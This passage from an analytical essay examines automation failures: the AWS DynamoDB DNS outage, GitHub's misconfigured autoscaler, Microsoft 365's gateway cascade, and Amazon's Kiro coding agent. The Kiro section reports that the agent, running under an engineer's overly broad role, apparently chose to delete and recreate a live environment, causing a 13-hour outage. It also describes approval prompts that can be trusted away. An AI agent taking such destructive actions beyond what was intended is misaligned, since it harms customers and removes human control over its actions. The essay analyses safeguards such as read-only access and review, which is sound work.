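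| 5:38 AM | 5:50 | DNS automation is off in every region |
| 6:52 AM | 7:04 | Monitoring detects failing load balancer health checks |
| 9:36 AM | 9:48 | Engineers turn off automatic failover |
| 10:36 AM | 10:48 | New servers receive their network settings promptly again |
| 1:50 PM | 14:02 | Launches of rented servers are back to normal |
| 2:09 PM | 14:21 | Engineers turn automatic failover back on |
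| 2:20 PM | 14:32 | Amazon's container services recover, and the main event ends |

Amazon uses a control system to manage the physical machines that host customers' rented servers. The system holds a lease on each machine and has to check the machine's state every few minutes to keep the lease. The check needs DynamoDB, so while DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired, and Amazon could not start new rented servers on a machine without a lease. Servers that were already running were unaffected, so here the data plane did fail static.

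At 2:25 AM the manager began to re-establish the leases. There were so many that they timed out before it could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue, so the manager kept working without making progress.

Huang and colleagues call this a metastable failure, meaning an overload that continues after its cause has gone. Slides for the same research by Isaacs, Aghayev and colleagues (2022) give an example. A system that can handle 1,000 requests per second receives 700. A disturbance cuts its capacity to 600, some requests fail, and users' programs try again, which raises the load to 1,400. When capacity returns to 1,000, the system is still overloaded, so requests keep failing and programs keep retrying. Isaacs and colleagues attribute four of Amazon's 15 major outages in the preceding decade to metastable failures.

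The usual remedies are to reduce the load or restart the system, but Amazon had "no established operational recovery procedure" for its physical-server manager. Engineers worked cautiously to avoid making the problem worse, and the first several measures they tried failed. At 4:14 AM, nearly two hours after DynamoDB's return, they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts cleared the queues, and 74 minutes later every physical machine had a lease.

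That moved the backlog to the system that sends network settings to new servers. This system was running late from 6:21 AM, so customers could launch servers that had no working network connection. Engineers brought the delays back to normal by 10:36 AM, then gradually removed the limits they had placed on launch requests.

### Health checks that removed working servers

The late network settings also disrupted Amazon's load balancers. A health-checking system brought new servers into service before their settings had arrived. Checks on these servers alternated between failing and passing, even when the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. The system removed capacity from DNS after each failure and restored it after each success.

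This switching overloaded the health-checking system. Its checks slowed, which triggered automatic failover between zones and took more capacity out of service. Customers whose remaining servers could not carry the load had connection errors. In Cloudsoft's example of bad health checks, a slow database also made working servers look unhealthy, but Amazon's system generated some of the load that slowed its checks.

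Route 53, like Amazon's load balancers, ignores health checks when all of them fail, according to AWS's documentation. That safeguard could not help when some servers failed their checks and others passed, or earlier that night, when DynamoDB's main record had no addresses left.

Monitoring detected the failing checks at 6:52 AM. Engineers' main task was to stop automatic failover from removing working servers, and they turned it off at 9:36 AM, two hours and 44 minutes after detection. This returned the healthy capacity to service and ended the errors. They turned failover back on at 2:09 PM, soon after server launches had recovered.

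Other control loops did damage because they relied on launching replacements. From 7:04 AM, automated systems terminated servers behind Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs, because health checks had failed. New servers were hard to launch, so Lambda ran short of capacity. An operator who suspends only an autoscaler's launch process gets much the same result, because terminations continue. Redshift, a data analysis service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but the replacements could not start and the affected databases were stuck halfway through the change. Staff finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the official end of the main event.

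Some customers saw this danger and paused their own automation. The software company Tonkean describes in *The AWS DynamoDB Incident* how it turned off the tool that automatically applied changes to its systems. Its existing servers still worked, but it could not have replaced any it lost, so an automatic repair could have brought its service down.

### A limit on removals

Amazon responded with a rate limit, which it calls velocity control, that caps how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. As a result, a load balancer may continue to send some traffic to dead servers after a real zone failure, but Amazon evidently considers this the smaller risk. Amazon also planned to slow the intake of new work in the system that distributes network settings whenever its queue grows long.

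The limit Amazon was adding to failover was similar to its response to an outage of S3, its file storage service, more than eight years earlier. *5 lessons from Amazon's S3 cloud blunder* (Lee, 2026) describes how an employee working on a slow billing system in February 2017 ran a command from an established playbook to take a few servers out of S3. One input was wrong, so the command removed many more servers than intended, and S3 was down for about three hours. Amazon said it would deal with the tool's ability to remove too much capacity too quickly.

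The 2017 outage is also a good argument against Nolan's suggestion that such limits should not apply to human operators. The employee involved had authorisation and a written procedure but still made a mistake, which a cap in the tool would have contained.

However, no cap on quantity would have stopped the DNS failure, because the clean-up deleted just one plan that looked obsolete, which is a normal amount of work for it. A useful safeguard would have to check the result, for example by refusing any deletion that would leave DynamoDB's main record empty.

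### Off for up to eight days

While others worked on the recovery, engineers switched off the DNS automation in every region, finishing at 5:38 AM. By then they knew about the race condition but not exactly how it worked. Because every region had the same setup, the same failure could have happened in any of the others at any time.

They could take this precaution because DynamoDB's DNS can fail static for a long time. Without the Planner and the Enactors, the existing records stay as they are and customers can still connect. The team could not easily add capacity, but it plans capacity weeks or months in advance and had no urgent need for more. By contrast, Google's network ran for only a few minutes without its control programs in 2019.

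According to Howard, the team had fixed the race and validated the fix by 22 October, deployed it to a first region by 24 October, and had the automation running normally again in all regions by 28 October. Amazon therefore ran DynamoDB without its DNS automation for up to eight days in some regions. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) reported in November that Amazon had yet to address the race, but it relied on the earlier summary and was already out of date.

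Ordinary tests were not enough to validate the fix, because a test could run a million times without producing the order of events that caused the failure. The team instead built a formal model, a mathematical description of the system that lets software check every possible sequence of steps. Younas (2025), working outside Amazon, reproduced the race condition with a simplified formal model. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) builds on that model and treats the DNS defect as only the trigger, with other weaknesses making the outage much longer.

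Amazon's model unexpectedly showed that the original design was correct. Small changes to the code over the years had introduced the race, so a model from the design stage would not have revealed it. Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, helped engineers compare the model with the code running on the day of the outage. Some of the differences it found were simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. It also singled out a failure in the logs that occurred more than a minute after the outage began. This was an effect rather than the cause, but it helped the engineers work out where to look. Hochstein hopes that AI will make it much easier to keep models up to date with code, which would make the models more valuable.

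### Had the operators lost track?

Unlike in the earlier cases of unnoticed delegation, the evidence here mostly suggests that the team knew what it had delegated. It knew that the Enactors changed DynamoDB's DNS records in response to new plans, and that their authority to do so came from the team's own design. It also knew how to stop them, and unlike Datadog's responders, it soon looked in the right place.

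They did not realise that the clean-up could delete the plan in use, because the code no longer matched the design they understood. In that respect Amazon's case resembles Google's in 2019, where a bug extended what the maintenance software could do. Orosz also asked whether one Enactor had ever fallen far behind before. Neither Amazon's summary nor Howard's talk answers this, so there may have been warning signs that nobody followed up.

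The engineers mainly lacked a practised way to do the automation's job without it. They had rehearsed with tools that depended on an Enactor, and they had no recovery procedure for the physical-server manager. They had also had few real outages to learn from. AWS publishes summaries of its most serious incidents, and the previous one about DynamoDB dates from September 2015, about four years before Howard joined the team. InfoQ quotes a consultant's estimate that availability over the five years to October 2025 was 99.95%, or about 22 hours of downtime, and this one outage accounts for well over half of that. Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they never use applies especially to a system this reliable.

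That night, the engineers had to install one working set of DNS records for DynamoDB. They could rehearse this in a test region with all three Enactors switched off. It is a much smaller job than running DynamoDB's DNS by hand, which no team could do with hundreds of thousands of records to maintain.

Amazon is building tests of how its physical-server manager recovers, which should fill one of the two gaps. It has not announced an equivalent test for DNS. Hochstein praises Howard's frankness about what slowed the engineers down, but points out that the talk's closing lessons do not include designing systems that people can diagnose and repair more easily.

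## GitHub, August 2026: an autoscaler that watched the wrong signal

Traffic at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code and work on it together, reached a new peak on 17 August 2026, and one service needed more capacity. The autoscaler added none because it was measuring a part of the service that still had room. Its failure to act caused harm, whereas in the outages at Reddit, Google and Datadog, automation took actions that nobody wanted.

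The outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. At its worst, about 20% of requests to the website and API failed, as did about half of the downloads of archives and raw files, according to GitHub's status report, which Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026) reproduces.

### The service and its sidecar

A sidecar is a helper program that runs next to each copy of a service and carries its traffic. GitHub's sidecars come from Istio, a widely used package for managing traffic between services. Each sidecar can handle only so many requests at once, and it can reach this concurrency limit while the service still has plenty of spare processor time.

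An autoscaler's scaling policy specifies what to measure and what level to aim for. In its status report, GitHub blames "a misconfigured policy that watched host service but not sidecar limits".

GitHub has not published the figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Ten copies of a service run at 45% processor load against a target of 60%, while their sidecars run at 95% of their limit. The Kubernetes formula gives 10 × 45/60 = 7.5, which rounds up to 8, so the autoscaler removes two copies. Each of the eight remaining sidecars would then need 119% of its limit, and requests start to queue or fail. If the policy had tracked the sidecars with a target of 70%, the formula would have given 10 × 95/70 ≈ 13.6, which rounds up to 14 copies, with each sidecar at 68% of its limit.

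This policy would fail at any level of traffic, because the sidecars fill up when the processors reach 47%, but the autoscaler adds copies only when they pass 66%. (In the example the autoscaler removes copies, whereas GitHub reports only that its sidecar did not scale up.) Once somebody knows about the problem, it is easy to fix, because the Kubernetes autoscaler can track several signals and run the largest number of copies that any of them requires.

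Processor load is a particularly poor signal when a service spends its time waiting. Hochstein (2026), in *GitHub, autoscaling, and the component substitution fallacy*, recalls an outage at Slack in 2021. Slack's servers gave each request a thread, a worker that can do only one thing at a time, and the threads all got stuck waiting for slow replies from other systems. The general relationship is

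$$\text{requests in progress} = \text{requests per second} \times \text{seconds per request}$$

If 500 requests arrive each second and each takes 0.1 seconds, 50 are in progress at any moment. If replies slow to 0.4 seconds each, 200 are in progress, although the processors have no more work than before. Slack's policy had a second rule based on the number of threads, and that rule did add servers.

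### How the overload spread

The full sidecar was in GitHub's Central US data centre. As requests backed up, four machines running the load-balancing software HAProxy reached their connection limits. Many services relied on those machines to identify users, so logins and permission checks slowed or failed across the site. Programs that got no answer retried, which added to the load.

The failure was hard to diagnose. According to GitHub's public updates, engineers were still looking for the root cause at 16:16 UTC, 2 hours and 48 minutes after the start, and found the component responsible 20 minutes later. They had already moved some traffic to Northern Virginia. Most services recovered immediately when engineers paused HAProxy on all four overloaded machines at once. GitHub does not explain why removing load balancers helped, but presumably the other machines could handle requests that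 those four had been accepting and then failing.

Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, took more than four hours longer. A code editor needs a token, a temporary credential, from a GitHub service before it can use Copilot. Slow replies from that service triggered a previously unknown bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and one failed request could set off many more. Token requests rose from the normal 7,000–9,000 per second to 70,000–100,000.

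Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, points out that nobody can fix an editor on its users' machines during an outage, so GitHub's engineers had to make changes in their own systems. They reduced retries in the gateway, blocked token requests at the load balancers, and then gradually let the requests through again. Changing the gateway's retries required a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review. Pull requests were among the services that failed that day, and Hochstein wonders whether the outage made this change harder.

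GitHub is now introducing retry budgets, which cap retries between its services as a share of ordinary traffic. With a budget of 10%, a service that normally gets 8,000 requests per second would get at most 800 retries per second on top, compared with the tenfold increase in August. Because the budgets apply only to traffic between GitHub's own services, the bug in VS Code needs a separate fix.

### A misconfigured policy but no configuration change

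Within days of blaming the outage on a misconfigured policy, GitHub seemed to contradict itself. In *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, chief technology officer Vlad Fedorov writes that neither this outage nor one on 6 August "was caused by a code or configuration change".

Both statements can be true. The policy was already wrong before 17 August, and rising traffic exposed the fault. Fedorov reports that monthly commits, the saved changes that programmers send to GitHub, had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. Suppose that the service in the invented example had a fixed minimum of ten copies and that its traffic grew at the same rate. In April its sidecars would have been at about 46% of their limit. The minimum alone would have kept the service healthy, so the policy would have looked fine even though it could never have added a copy in time.

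Hochstein asks whether GitHub wrote the policy before adopting sidecars. If so, the policy may have been right at first and become wrong when engineers added sidecars without changing it. This isn't clear from public accounts. Either way, a review of recent changes would not have found the fault, and there was no recent change to undo.

The statement about the outage on 6 August is true only in a narrow sense. According to GitHub's availability report for the month (GitHub, 2026), the outage began with a routine software release. The new software was harmless, but replacing the running copies briefly reduced capacity, and sidecars ran short of processor time and memory. GitHub planned repairs that included autoscaling for part of the sidecar network. Engineers had therefore seen sidecars run short of resources in another service eleven days before the second outage. GitHub does not say whether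 anyone checked the sidecars elsewhere in the meantime.

Fedorov calls both outages capacity failures and says GitHub has added more than 3 million processor cores this year. The added cores surely help with growth, but a service can't use spare hardware if its autoscaler never allocates it.

An engineer asking the four questions about delegated authority could have correctly answered the second, "On what signal does it act?", by reading the policy. The autoscaler acted on the load on the main service, which sounds reasonable. To see the danger, the engineer would also have needed to know that the sidecar would fill up first.

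### Who owns a scaling policy

Hochstein thinks few engineers are in a position to know that. Each service behaves differently under load, so each scaling policy is effectively custom-made. A team that builds the search function, for example, also owns a small control system with its own settings, though the team's members are "almost certainly not autoscaling experts". He is not surprised that one of these policies was wrong.

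He says himself that this is informed speculation, since GitHub has not said who wrote the policy. But it fits how companies usually divide the work. Someone can create a Kubernetes autoscaler with one command, without understanding how the service fails.

Google automated much of this work for its teams with Autopilot, which helps with the mathematics of scaling but only partly with the choice of signal. Autopilot still needed a formula from people who knew the service when past processor use was a poor guide, as it was for Google's file servers. A good policy needs both someone who understands the service and someone who understands control loops, but at most companies they rarely look at a policy together.

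According to Hochstein, load testing is the only real way to check a policy. Engineers send a service increasing amounts of artificial traffic to see what fails first. A load test of GitHub's service could have shown the sidecar filling up while the autoscaler did nothing, if the test had included the sidecar and run with the autoscaler on. Hochstein asks readers whether they load test all their services, and evidently expects them to say no.

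An alert would take less work and be a partial substitute. It could go off whenever any part of a service is above 80% of its limit and the autoscaler is not adding capacity. GitHub is now reviewing its lower-priority processor and memory alerts to find components that could fail in a sudden spike, which suggests that some useful warnings had been ranked too low for anyone to act on. It is also correcting its scaling policies to include sidecars and checking their limits across the affected services.

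GitHub's plans for the following month included more automation of capacity management. With commits doubling in about four months, it can hardly manage capacity by hand. But each new autoscaler will also need a signal, and someone will have to notice if that signal becomes unreliable.

### Blaming one faulty part

ITPro's headline, *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements*, reduces a long chain of events to one defect. Hochstein warns against this kind of simplification in the second point. David Woods, the researcher behind Woods' Theorem, uses the term "component substitution fallacy" for the belief that the way to make a system reliable is to find and fix its defective components.

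The argument against that belief starts from the fact that any large system contains many undiscovered defects at any given moment and usually works anyway. A defect alone is therefore not enough to cause an outage, so engineers also need to study how the parts affect one another. At GitHub, those parts included traffic growth, bots copying the site's content in bulk, the policy, the sidecar, the load balancers and two kinds of retry.

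It is not clear that fixing any one of these problems would have prevented the whole outage. A correct autoscaling policy would have given the sidecars enough room, but the load balancers would still have faced record traffic, and outsiders cannot tell whether they would have coped. If retries had been strictly limited, the sidecars would still have filled up, but the outage would probably have been smaller and Copilot would probably have recovered sooner.

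Hochstein agrees that GitHub should fix the policy, and his argument doesn't imply that all defects are equally important. In its availability report, GitHub wrote that the "core weakness" included both the sidecar's failure to scale and retries that had no firm bounds. GitHub therefore already explains the incident as an interaction, and its list of repairs covers retries, load balancers and failover between regions as well as scaling policies. The fallacy is more of a danger for readers who check only their own sidecars.

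His better complaint is that every item on the list aims to prevent a repeat of this outage. The next one will probably be different. The tools that helped on 17 August let engineers move traffic between regions, pause particular machines and refuse one type of request. Companies that want to be ready for an unfamiliar failure need general tools like these and the ability to use them quickly.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

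Microsoft had a much larger outage three months later, in which automation seems to have acted on a correct signal. Most users of its email service, Exchange Online, could not reach their mailboxes from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's final report. Microsoft said no cyberattack or AI agents were involved.

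The failure was in the gateway servers that carry connections to Exchange and many other services. A fix that Microsoft installed on them in July contained a latent fault that made a server seize up under heavy load. Microsoft's final report (2026) lists three conditions that triggered the fault: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Without the fault, this combination would have been within normal limits.

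*Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects the company's statements from those two days, including one that a problem was causing servers to "fail automated health checks and become unavailable". Microsoft described these servers as unresponsive in its reports, so the checks were probably right about them, unlike the Amazon checks that removed working servers in October 2025.

The damage came when Microsoft's systems automatically sent the traffic to servers that were still healthy, and the extra load triggered the same fault there. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding, according to the preliminary report reprinted in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) adds that the extra load came from this rerouting, not from an overall increase in traffic. If servers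 share a fixed amount of traffic evenly and 80% of them fail, each remaining server has to carry five times its usual load.

Taking four overloaded machines out of service ended most of the outage at GitHub, whereas each server that dropped out at Microsoft made the others more likely to fail. A health check on a single server cannot distinguish these situations, because the difference is how much spare capacity the other servers have. When they have none, sending traffic back to a server that has stopped working does not help either. The system has to turn some requests away, as GitHub's engineers did with Copilot tokens.

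*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Microsoft executive vice president Charles Lamanna as saying that the usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse the July fix, which was several months old. Engineers instead wrote a new update and restarted the servers in batches, because waiting traffic overwhelmed any servers that came back too soon.

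The July fix passed Microsoft's load tests, but those tests mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The fault was worse on newer machines with more cores.

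## Amazon's Kiro agent: an engineer's permissions and read-only access

Microsoft said that no AI agents were involved in its November outage, but one was involved in an Amazon outage in December 2025. Engineers had let the agent, called Kiro, make changes to the system that failed. Kiro is a coding tool that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also uses internally. It can read and write files, run commands and call Amazon's cloud services. In August 2026 the Kiro team described another use inside Amazon, in which the agent investigates faults in live systems with read-only credentials.

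### The Cost Explorer outage

The Financial Times reported the December outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. The outage took down Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to analyse their spending. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report, Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" (the servers, settings and other resources that a service runs on), and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon's postmortem was internal, so outsiders have to rely on anonymous employees and press statements.

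Deleting and recreating systems is normal in cloud engineering. Datadog replaces its servers instead of patching them, and starting over is often the quickest fix in a test environment. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) says, without giving a source, that Kiro carried out the replacement through CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds infrastructure from a written template. If this is right, the agent used an ordinary tool as intended, but on a live system. Automatic replacement also caused harm at Reddit and Datadog, where some of the servers held data. Nobody has said publicly whether Cost Explorer lost data, but the 13-hour outage suggests that recreating the environment was much harder than deleting it.

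Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February that blamed the outage on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual action. According to Amazon, the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no computing, storage, database or AI services. The company said it had received no customer inquiries about the outage, and it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Amazon said it did this to learn from the incident, not because the impact was large.

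Amazon's spokespeople told journalists that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", which one of them described to The Stack as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". They said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. They also said that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

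### What is agreed and what is disputed

| Point | Financial Times report | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Affected system | A customer-facing system | Agrees: Cost Explorer, in one region in mainland China |
| Kiro's involvement | Engineers let it make changes | A coincidence |
| The deletion | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Neither confirms nor denies it |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
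| The engineer's permissions | Kiro had the same ones, and nobody else had to approve the change | Agrees that they were too broad |
| Main cause | Employees point to an agent working without intervention | User error in access controls |
| Second event | An outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another AI coding tool | Not in AWS |

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon did not address the reported deletion. Amazon answered the article point by point and flatly denied one of its claims, so it would probably have denied the deletion too if it could. That makes it likely that the deletion happened, though the direct evidence still comes from anonymous sources. Amazon also gave no other figure for the duration.

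The disagreement about the second event is narrower than "entirely false" suggests. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere within Amazon. So the Financial Times was apparently wrong to count it as an AWS outage, but Amazon does not seem to deny that something happened.

Quinn also objects to the figure of one region in 39, saying that Cost Explorer failed for AWS's whole mainland China partition, a group of regions that AWS runs separately from the rest. AWS told The Decoder that the outage affected one of its two regions there. Both accounts could be true if Cost Explorer serves the partition from a single region. Either way, the outage did little harm, and a senior AWS employee quoted by the Financial Times called both incidents "small but entirely foreseeable".

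### Was it user error?

The outage, as reported, required both a role that permitted the deletion and an agent that chose it. Amazon's explanation covers only the role. It is a good partial explanation, because with a narrower role the same choice would have produced an error message instead of an outage. Narrowing the role is also more dependable than trying to ensure that an agent never makes a bad choice.

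Amazon's claim that the same issue could occur with any developer tool is less convincing. Any tool could have used the role, but a conventional deployment script runs only the commands its author wrote. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but might well have hesitated or asked a colleague first.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* gives an example of this difference. An employee, a conventional program and an AI agent are each assigned to process approved invoices, and a subscription comes up for renewal. The employee recognises a new commitment and refers it to someone else. The program stops because the renewal is outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription supports its task and try to pay. Even if all three could make payments, only the agent would be likely to make this one.

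Amazon's own documentation describes the same kind of mistake. Its list of risks includes Kiro terminating servers in use when asked to "optimize my EC2 instances" (the customer's rented servers), and deleting important configuration files when asked to clean up old files. In both examples the user asks for something harmless and the agent picks a destructive way to do it. The same page makes users responsible for everything Kiro does, so a user has to answer for an outage even when the agent made the bad choice that caused it.

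Amazon has taken a broader view of user error before. After an employee's mistyped input took down its S3 storage service in 2017, the company changed the tool that had let one command remove so much, without having to decide whether the employee or the tool was the real cause. In the Cost Explorer case, too, the role set what the agent could do, the agent chose among those actions, and the engineers let it work on a live system. A single incident isn't enough to tell how much more often an agent makes such a choice than an engineer does.

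### Authority that nobody granted to the agent

Whoever holds valid credentials for an AWS role can use all of its permissions. Engineers usually keep these credentials where the command-line tools on their computers can find them, and other programs they start can normally find them too. When Kiro runs a command, AWS receives a request with the engineer's credentials and checks whether the role allows it. The result is the same whether the engineer or the agent wrote the command.

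Someone gave the role its permissions, someone let the engineer use that role, and the engineer started Kiro. Each step could look unremarkable, but together they gave an AI agent the power to delete a live environment, possibly without anyone at Amazon deciding that it should have that power. Google's maintenance software gained control over several sites in a similar way in 2019, through two ordinary settings and a bug.

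Companies have a good reason to let agents inherit permissions. *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents*, by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, treats it as a requirement that each session inherit the permissions of the engineer who started it. Otherwise a junior engineer could use an agent to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. The engineer's permissions are therefore a useful upper limit on the agent's, but they usually go far beyond what the task needs.

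Employers give engineers broad permissions partly because they trust people not to use every permission they have. Suppose an engineer's role allows deleting live environments because this is necessary about once every two years. The engineer does not consider it the rest of the time. An agent with the same role may consider deletion whenever something is broken, perhaps dozens of times a day across a company. The permission was reasonably safe when it depended on one person's restraint, but it is much riskier when an agent has it.

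The first of the four questions about delegated authority had the worst answer here. The role's permissions were "broader than expected", so at least some of the people responsible did not know what it allowed. They could have looked the permissions up, which UniSuper could not do with its blank field. The third question is harder to answer here than it was for Amazon's autoscaling service, which has its own role that a customer can inspect. An agent working under an engineer's role does not appear on a list of roles. AWS now recommends that an agent carry its own identity as well as the user's, and it previewed a service for this in December 2026. However, KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* points out that an agent under a broad role inherits that role's permissions whatever its identity is called.

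An engineer can avoid the problem by giving the agent different credentials. *HowTo give Kiro safe access to your AWS environment* (2026) explains how to start Kiro with a separate configuration that contains only a read-only profile. It also adds an empty credentials file so that the software doesn't fall back on the engineer's usual one. The engineer then asks Kiro to list the available profiles, and if an administrator's profile appears, the separation has failed. Setup takes a few minutes, but the engineer has to start Kiro with a special command every time, and using the normal command out of habit gives the agent its old permissions back.

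### Approval by one person or by two

Amazon says Kiro asks before acting, but whether somebody approved the deletion depends on the settings. Kiro's documentation describes a prompt with three options: "Yes", "Trust" and "No". "Yes" approves one action. "Trust" approves the tool for the rest of the session, along with any requests from that tool already waiting. One tool can run any command, so an engineer who trusts it to list some files may also have approved a later deletion. Other settings turn the prompts off, and the documentation warns against using these on live systems.

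Amazon has not said which of these applied in December. If the engineer approved a request to delete the environment, the problem was careless approval, possibly through automation bias. If the engineer had trusted the tool earlier or switched the prompts off, nobody saw the decision, and the problem was unnoticed delegation. The employee's remark that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" fits the second explanation better.

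Frequent prompts also wear people down. Kiro Crew, a newer product in the same family, lets a user approve several waiting actions from a list with one click. This is convenient when an agent needs to read 20 files, but a deletion is easy to miss in a long list. Kiro now lets a company's administrators forbid an action or require a prompt for it, and individual engineers cannot loosen these rules. Administrators cannot use them to approve anything in advance. In the documentation's example, an administrator blocks commands that begin with "rm", which deletes files. This would not stop a command that deletes a cloud environment, because that command begins differently.

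The Financial Times reported that changes like these would normally have needed a second person's approval, but that in both incidents the engineers did not need it. Amazon treated the AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them. There are several ways in which such a rule can fail to apply to an agent:

- The rule may cover only the usual route. If colleagues review code before a deployment system installs it, an agent that acts on the live system directly never reaches the review.
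- The company may count an engineer and an agent as two parties. The agent proposes a change and the engineer approves it, but only one person has looked at it.
- The second person may approve the task and not the action. A colleague who agrees that Kiro should fix a fault in Cost Explorer has not agreed to a deletion, because the agent has not yet chosen how to fix it.

The last of these could also weaken Amazon's remedy. "Peer review for production access" might mean that a colleague checks each change, or only that a colleague approves the engineer's access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If colleagues review only access, fewer people and agents would reach live systems, but an agent with access could still decide to delete something.

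Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands on live systems, with or without AI. A rule like that would have prevented this outage, but engineers sometimes need direct access in an emergency, as Amazon's did when they restored DynamoDB's records in October 2025.

Review also takes time that companies may not have. Quinn objects that Amazon's remedy needs the people it has been laying off by the thousand. Knowing about the risk also does not seem to make developers review every change. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

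### An agent that investigates but cannot repair

The later use of Kiro avoids much of this because fewer of the agent's actions need approval. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the Kiro team uses the tool on its own service. Somarouthu is a developer on that team and the article appears on the product's website, so this is Amazon's own account of a product it sells.

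The team runs the servers that pass users' requests to AI models from several companies. When an alarm goes off, someone has to triage it by finding out whether the problem is real, what broke and who is affected. An alarm about a drop in availability could result from a lack of capacity, fraud, a bad software release or alarm settings that are too sensitive. The evidence for each cause is in a different place, and each finding determines what to check next.

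The process now works as follows:

1. An alarm opens a ticket, and a program starts a separate agent session for it.
2. The agent looks through an index of 107 playbooks, which are written instructions for particular situations, and opens the one that matches.
3. It searches logs and checks AWS accounts with read-only credentials. It can hand simpler searches to cheaper models and put ambiguous questions to models from three companies. If they disagree, it gathers more evidence.
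4. It posts its findings on the ticket, with a link from each claim to the query behind it.
5. The engineer on call reads the findings and decides what to do.

In Somarouthu's main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's replies were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had confirmed that customers were affected, ruled out other explanations and recommended a next step. The engineer only had to type one sentence telling the agent to escalate the problem or deal with the bug.

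A diagnosis in under 15 minutes is very fast for a Sunday night, but it didn't settle whether the cause was a software bug or a problem with adding capacity. The time is not directly comparable with the 50 minutes Amazon's engineers took to locate the DynamoDB fault, because that failure was much larger. A quick diagnosis could also be wrong and send a tired engineer in the wrong direction.

Another example is better evidence that the agent is useful. An alarm seemed to indicate a capacity shortage across a whole model. The agent matched every error to its request's routing record and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the service's isolated groups of servers. The other groups had none. This pointed to uneven quotas and exposed a latent fault in another system. An engineer could have done the same work, but probably not during a weekend incident.

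### What read-only access protects

According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. The limits on the agent's credentials provide the protection. If it decided to delete and recreate a service, AWS would refuse the request. A high share of reads would not be enough, since a single other call could delete an environment. The figure does show that the limits barely hinder the agent's work here, because triage is nearly all reading.

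The agent may not change anything in the AWS accounts it inspects, and an engineer decides whether to escalate a problem or fix it. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent can draft a new playbook, which engineers review. It does, however, post on tickets and correct documentation that has misled it. When several agents notice the same incident, a shared tracker keeps them from filing duplicate reports with another team.

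The agent's most far-reaching writes are to its own instructions. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and adds it to every future session. Somarouthu admits that the system once accepted whatever text was pending as a lesson, whether or not it was one, though the team has since fixed this. A bad lesson could have influenced every later investigation until someone removed it, even though the agent's access to AWS would still have been read-only. Similarly, in a case from the SNAFUcatchers workshop, engineers edited a recipe for one test server and changed several hundred machines. Permission to edit shared instructions needs as much care as permission to change servers.

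The arrangement does well on most of the four questions. The agent can read but not change the AWS accounts, it acts when a ticket arrives, and engineers write and review its configuration as they do code. The links to queries let the engineer check a claim without repeating the whole investigation. But Bainbridge's warnings about lapsing attention and fading skills still apply, and an engineer who has read 200 correct diagnoses may stop following the links.

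### Bad advice and reviewed changes

Read-only access does not stop a person from acting on the agent's mistakes. In March 2026 Amazon's retail site had a series of outages. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user error affect more than it should have. According to Quinn's summary of the company's account, an engineer in that incident followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from outdated internal documentation.

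An AI tool with no permissions of its own could have caused this outage, because the engineer supplied the permissions. Amazon's explanation is more useful than its "user error, not AI" statement a month earlier, because it includes the fact that nothing limited what one mistaken person could do. Such a limit works whether the mistake came from the engineer, the tool or the document.

Better documents would help too. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, an Amazon paper, describes an agent that guides operators through a runbook, the written procedure for handling an incident. Afterwards, the agent evaluates the outcome and suggests edits to the runbook where it found gaps. Amazon tried this for 17 weeks on 232 incidents. Because the agent works from the same runbook as the operators, they can read and correct the instructions it relies on.

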